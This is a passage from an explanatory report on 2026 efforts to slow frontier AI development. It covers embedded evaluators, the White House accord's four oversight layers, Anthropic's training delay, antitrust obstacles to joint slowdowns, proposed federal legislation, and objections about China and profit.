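Amodei called the first step the key to making any promise about pace verifiable. Competitors can see when a company releases a model, but it would take someone inside to notice if the company delayed its releases while using ever stronger models internally to speed up its research. Embedded evaluators can also start work before any agreement exists. In the worked example based on Askell and colleagues' paper, this would raise *p*, a developer's confidence in its rival, before anyone asks the developer to give up much.

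An evaluator still needs a way to measure speed. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged so widely that METR could not have said with confidence whether the company had broken an agreement not to exceed twice its earlier pace. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, for example with the hardware methods described earlier, but it would miss progress from better algorithms.

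ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires far less trust than any of these agreements would.

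### What the other companies promised

Within days, Altman, Musk and other industry leaders said AI development needed to slow down. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

This exchange is some evidence that one company's openness can lead another to open up. OpenAI promised access days after Anthropic did and named its first four partners two months later. But OpenAI was responding to a public promise, which it could see without any audit. It copied a form of checking and did not promise to train its models more slowly. Its evaluators also got narrower access than Altman had suggested.

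Amodei had long hoped for this kind of imitation, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. When a new employee says that some responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few people have done this, he wrote, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

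If this is right, good practices spread partly because they help companies hire people. This works more by offsetting what companies give up for safety than by building trust between rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but noted that job candidates might praise a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. His larger objection was that Anthropic sets an example by staying near the front, which also pushes its competitors to build more powerful systems.

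### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which develops models under the name xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

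Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, each of which checks the ones before it. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, as Stan reports:

| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and in use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
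| **Internal team** | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| **External auditor** | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| **Board committee** | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The deadlines make these promises easier to check than most of the ethics principles that Brundage and colleagues complained about in 2020. On January 1, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies didn't agree on a date for finishing the audits, and each writes its own minimum standards, so a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and low standards.

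The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. In the accord, the companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

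Another reason the accord is a weak test of mutual restraint is that none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors also report to the company's own board, so a competitor may learn only that an audit took place. The companies did promise to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on what auditors should tell everyone else.

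### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to let outsiders test their models, share information about risks and protect their models' weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

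A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since it may have had good security that it didn't disclose. But a competitor reading the same public documents couldn't have told the difference. The promise to protect weights matters in a race because stolen weights can give a rival months of progress at once. Companies disclosed little about their security when silence carried no penalty, so competitors have reason to want the 2026 accord to require more than a signature. The deadlines help, and publishing a summary of each audit would too.

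### Anthropic's training delay

Besides opening Anthropic to evaluators, Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

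Amodei said no incident had led to the delay, and no rival had promised to match it. The delay seems to contradict the July statement, which said that competitive pressure keeps companies from slowing alone, but that pressure is weaker on a leader. Before the announcement, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described Anthropic as winning the race. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, so it gave up much less than six weeks of progress.

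The worked example shows how this can happen without any verification. Suppose a developer loses only 1 by being careful, and another 1 if it is overtaken while careful. If each developer still gains 10 when both are careful, and a cheater still gains 4, the threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. A developer would then be careful even if it thought its rival would probably be hasty.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The figure depends on the group's model of how AI progresses, but a small effect is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work and the others continue. Such a small effect also shows why the signatories of the July statement wanted a way to slow the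 whole frontier.

The delay is therefore evidence that a leading company will take a precaution that requires fairly little sacrifice. It is weaker evidence that trust between rivals calms a race, since Anthropic did not cite anything an auditor had found at OpenAI, and OpenAI's assessors had barely started. The evidence for trust would be stronger if a second company delayed its own training because evaluators had confirmed Anthropic's delay.

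### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes a joint delay much riskier than a solitary one. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may usually delay a product on its own. But if competitors agree to delay, customers get worse products than competition would have given them, and a court may treat the agreement much like one to raise prices. Brundage and colleagues warned in an appendix to their 2020 report that even cooperation for good purposes, such as making claims verifiable, could raise antitrust problems.

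Good intentions are a poor defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineers' code of ethics that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider this argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that judges could ask only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good. AI developers who say competition makes them cut corners on safety are making an argument very similar to the engineers'.

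Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to slow down. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case the same year. An antitrust exemption broad enough to let AI companies slow down dangerous research could also let them delay safety features that one of them would otherwise have offered first.

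On September 21, about a week after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

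Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, so one of the companies' main contacts in government is a leading skeptic of the exemption.

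Independent experts were hardly more enthusiastic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but in mid-November many still wanted government guidance, such as letters on whether officials would challenge a particular plan. One feared that weighing safety against competition would contradict the ruling in the engineers' case and invite companies to offer other excuses. Another thought it would be best to regulate AI developers directly.

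The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. Setting common tests is probably legally safer than agreeing on release dates, since competitors in many industries set technical standards together. Each company could also commit publicly to its own conditions for slowing down, as Anthropic has in its safety policy, though a court might still ask whether matching promises amounted to an agreement.

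Verification can raise antitrust concerns, because officials are suspicious when competing developers exchange plans. A shared auditor would reduce this problem but would not make a forbidden agreement legal.

### Proposed legislation

A law could require companies to slow down without any of them making an agreement with a competitor. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts:

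- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Speed limits would prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.
- The law would provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

The first three parts would mostly produce evidence, while the last two would restrain what companies do with their models. Making evaluators compulsory would fix a weakness of the current arrangements, which let a company cancel a check it volunteered for. The hard part would be writing a speed limit that an evaluator could measure.

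Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also argued that a company that obeys the law should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agreed on both points. Liability affects the race because it makes rushing more expensive, even where the law has no specific rule.

Amodei supported three other bills, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, to keep China from using the time gained. None of them, including the chip-tracking bill described earlier, would let one American developer see what another is doing. The administration prefers to let the companies police themselves, so it seems unlikely to push for the five parts of Amodei's proposal soon.

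### China, profit and the companies in the lead

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei takes this seriously and considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead of a rival that moves at the leader's normal pace. If the leader slows by a fraction *s*, it loses *s* months of its lead every month, so the rival draws level after *L*/*s* months:

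| Leader's head start | Slows by 20% | Slows by 50% | Stops completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 month** | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| **6 months** | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |

If the leader slowed by a fifth, the rival would take two and a half years to close a six-month lead, but only five months to close a one-month lead. So Amodei's reply is convincing if the American lead is large and export controls protect it, but much less so if China is close behind or can copy American models cheaply. The controls also make his third step harder, because a Chinese government that is being denied chips may see a proposed speed limit as another attempt to keep it behind.

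The same table shows why the companies would need to slow down together. The leading American developers may all be months ahead of China but only weeks apart from each other. If so, they could slow down together without losing their lead over China, but a company that slowed down alone could fall behind the others.

Profit is a second obstacle. According to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for stock market listings that could break records. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. In *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Shareholders would give the company another reason not to wait. Karpf also thought that embedded evaluators would lack the power of bank supervisors, whose findings matter because the government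 can impose serious penalties.

Other critics suspect that the leaders want to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on pace that binds everyone keeps the companies in their current order. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rival that is behind could take this to mean that it will never catch up.

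But a leader would find it hard to accept a limit without that reassurance, since it would be slowing down only to be overtaken. One way to reconcile the two is to limit only the most dangerous work, such as letting AI run its own development, and only once a developer reaches a certain level of capability. Smaller companies could keep catching up until they reached the same level. Someone other than the leaders would have to choose that level, and an auditor would have to check the leaders first.
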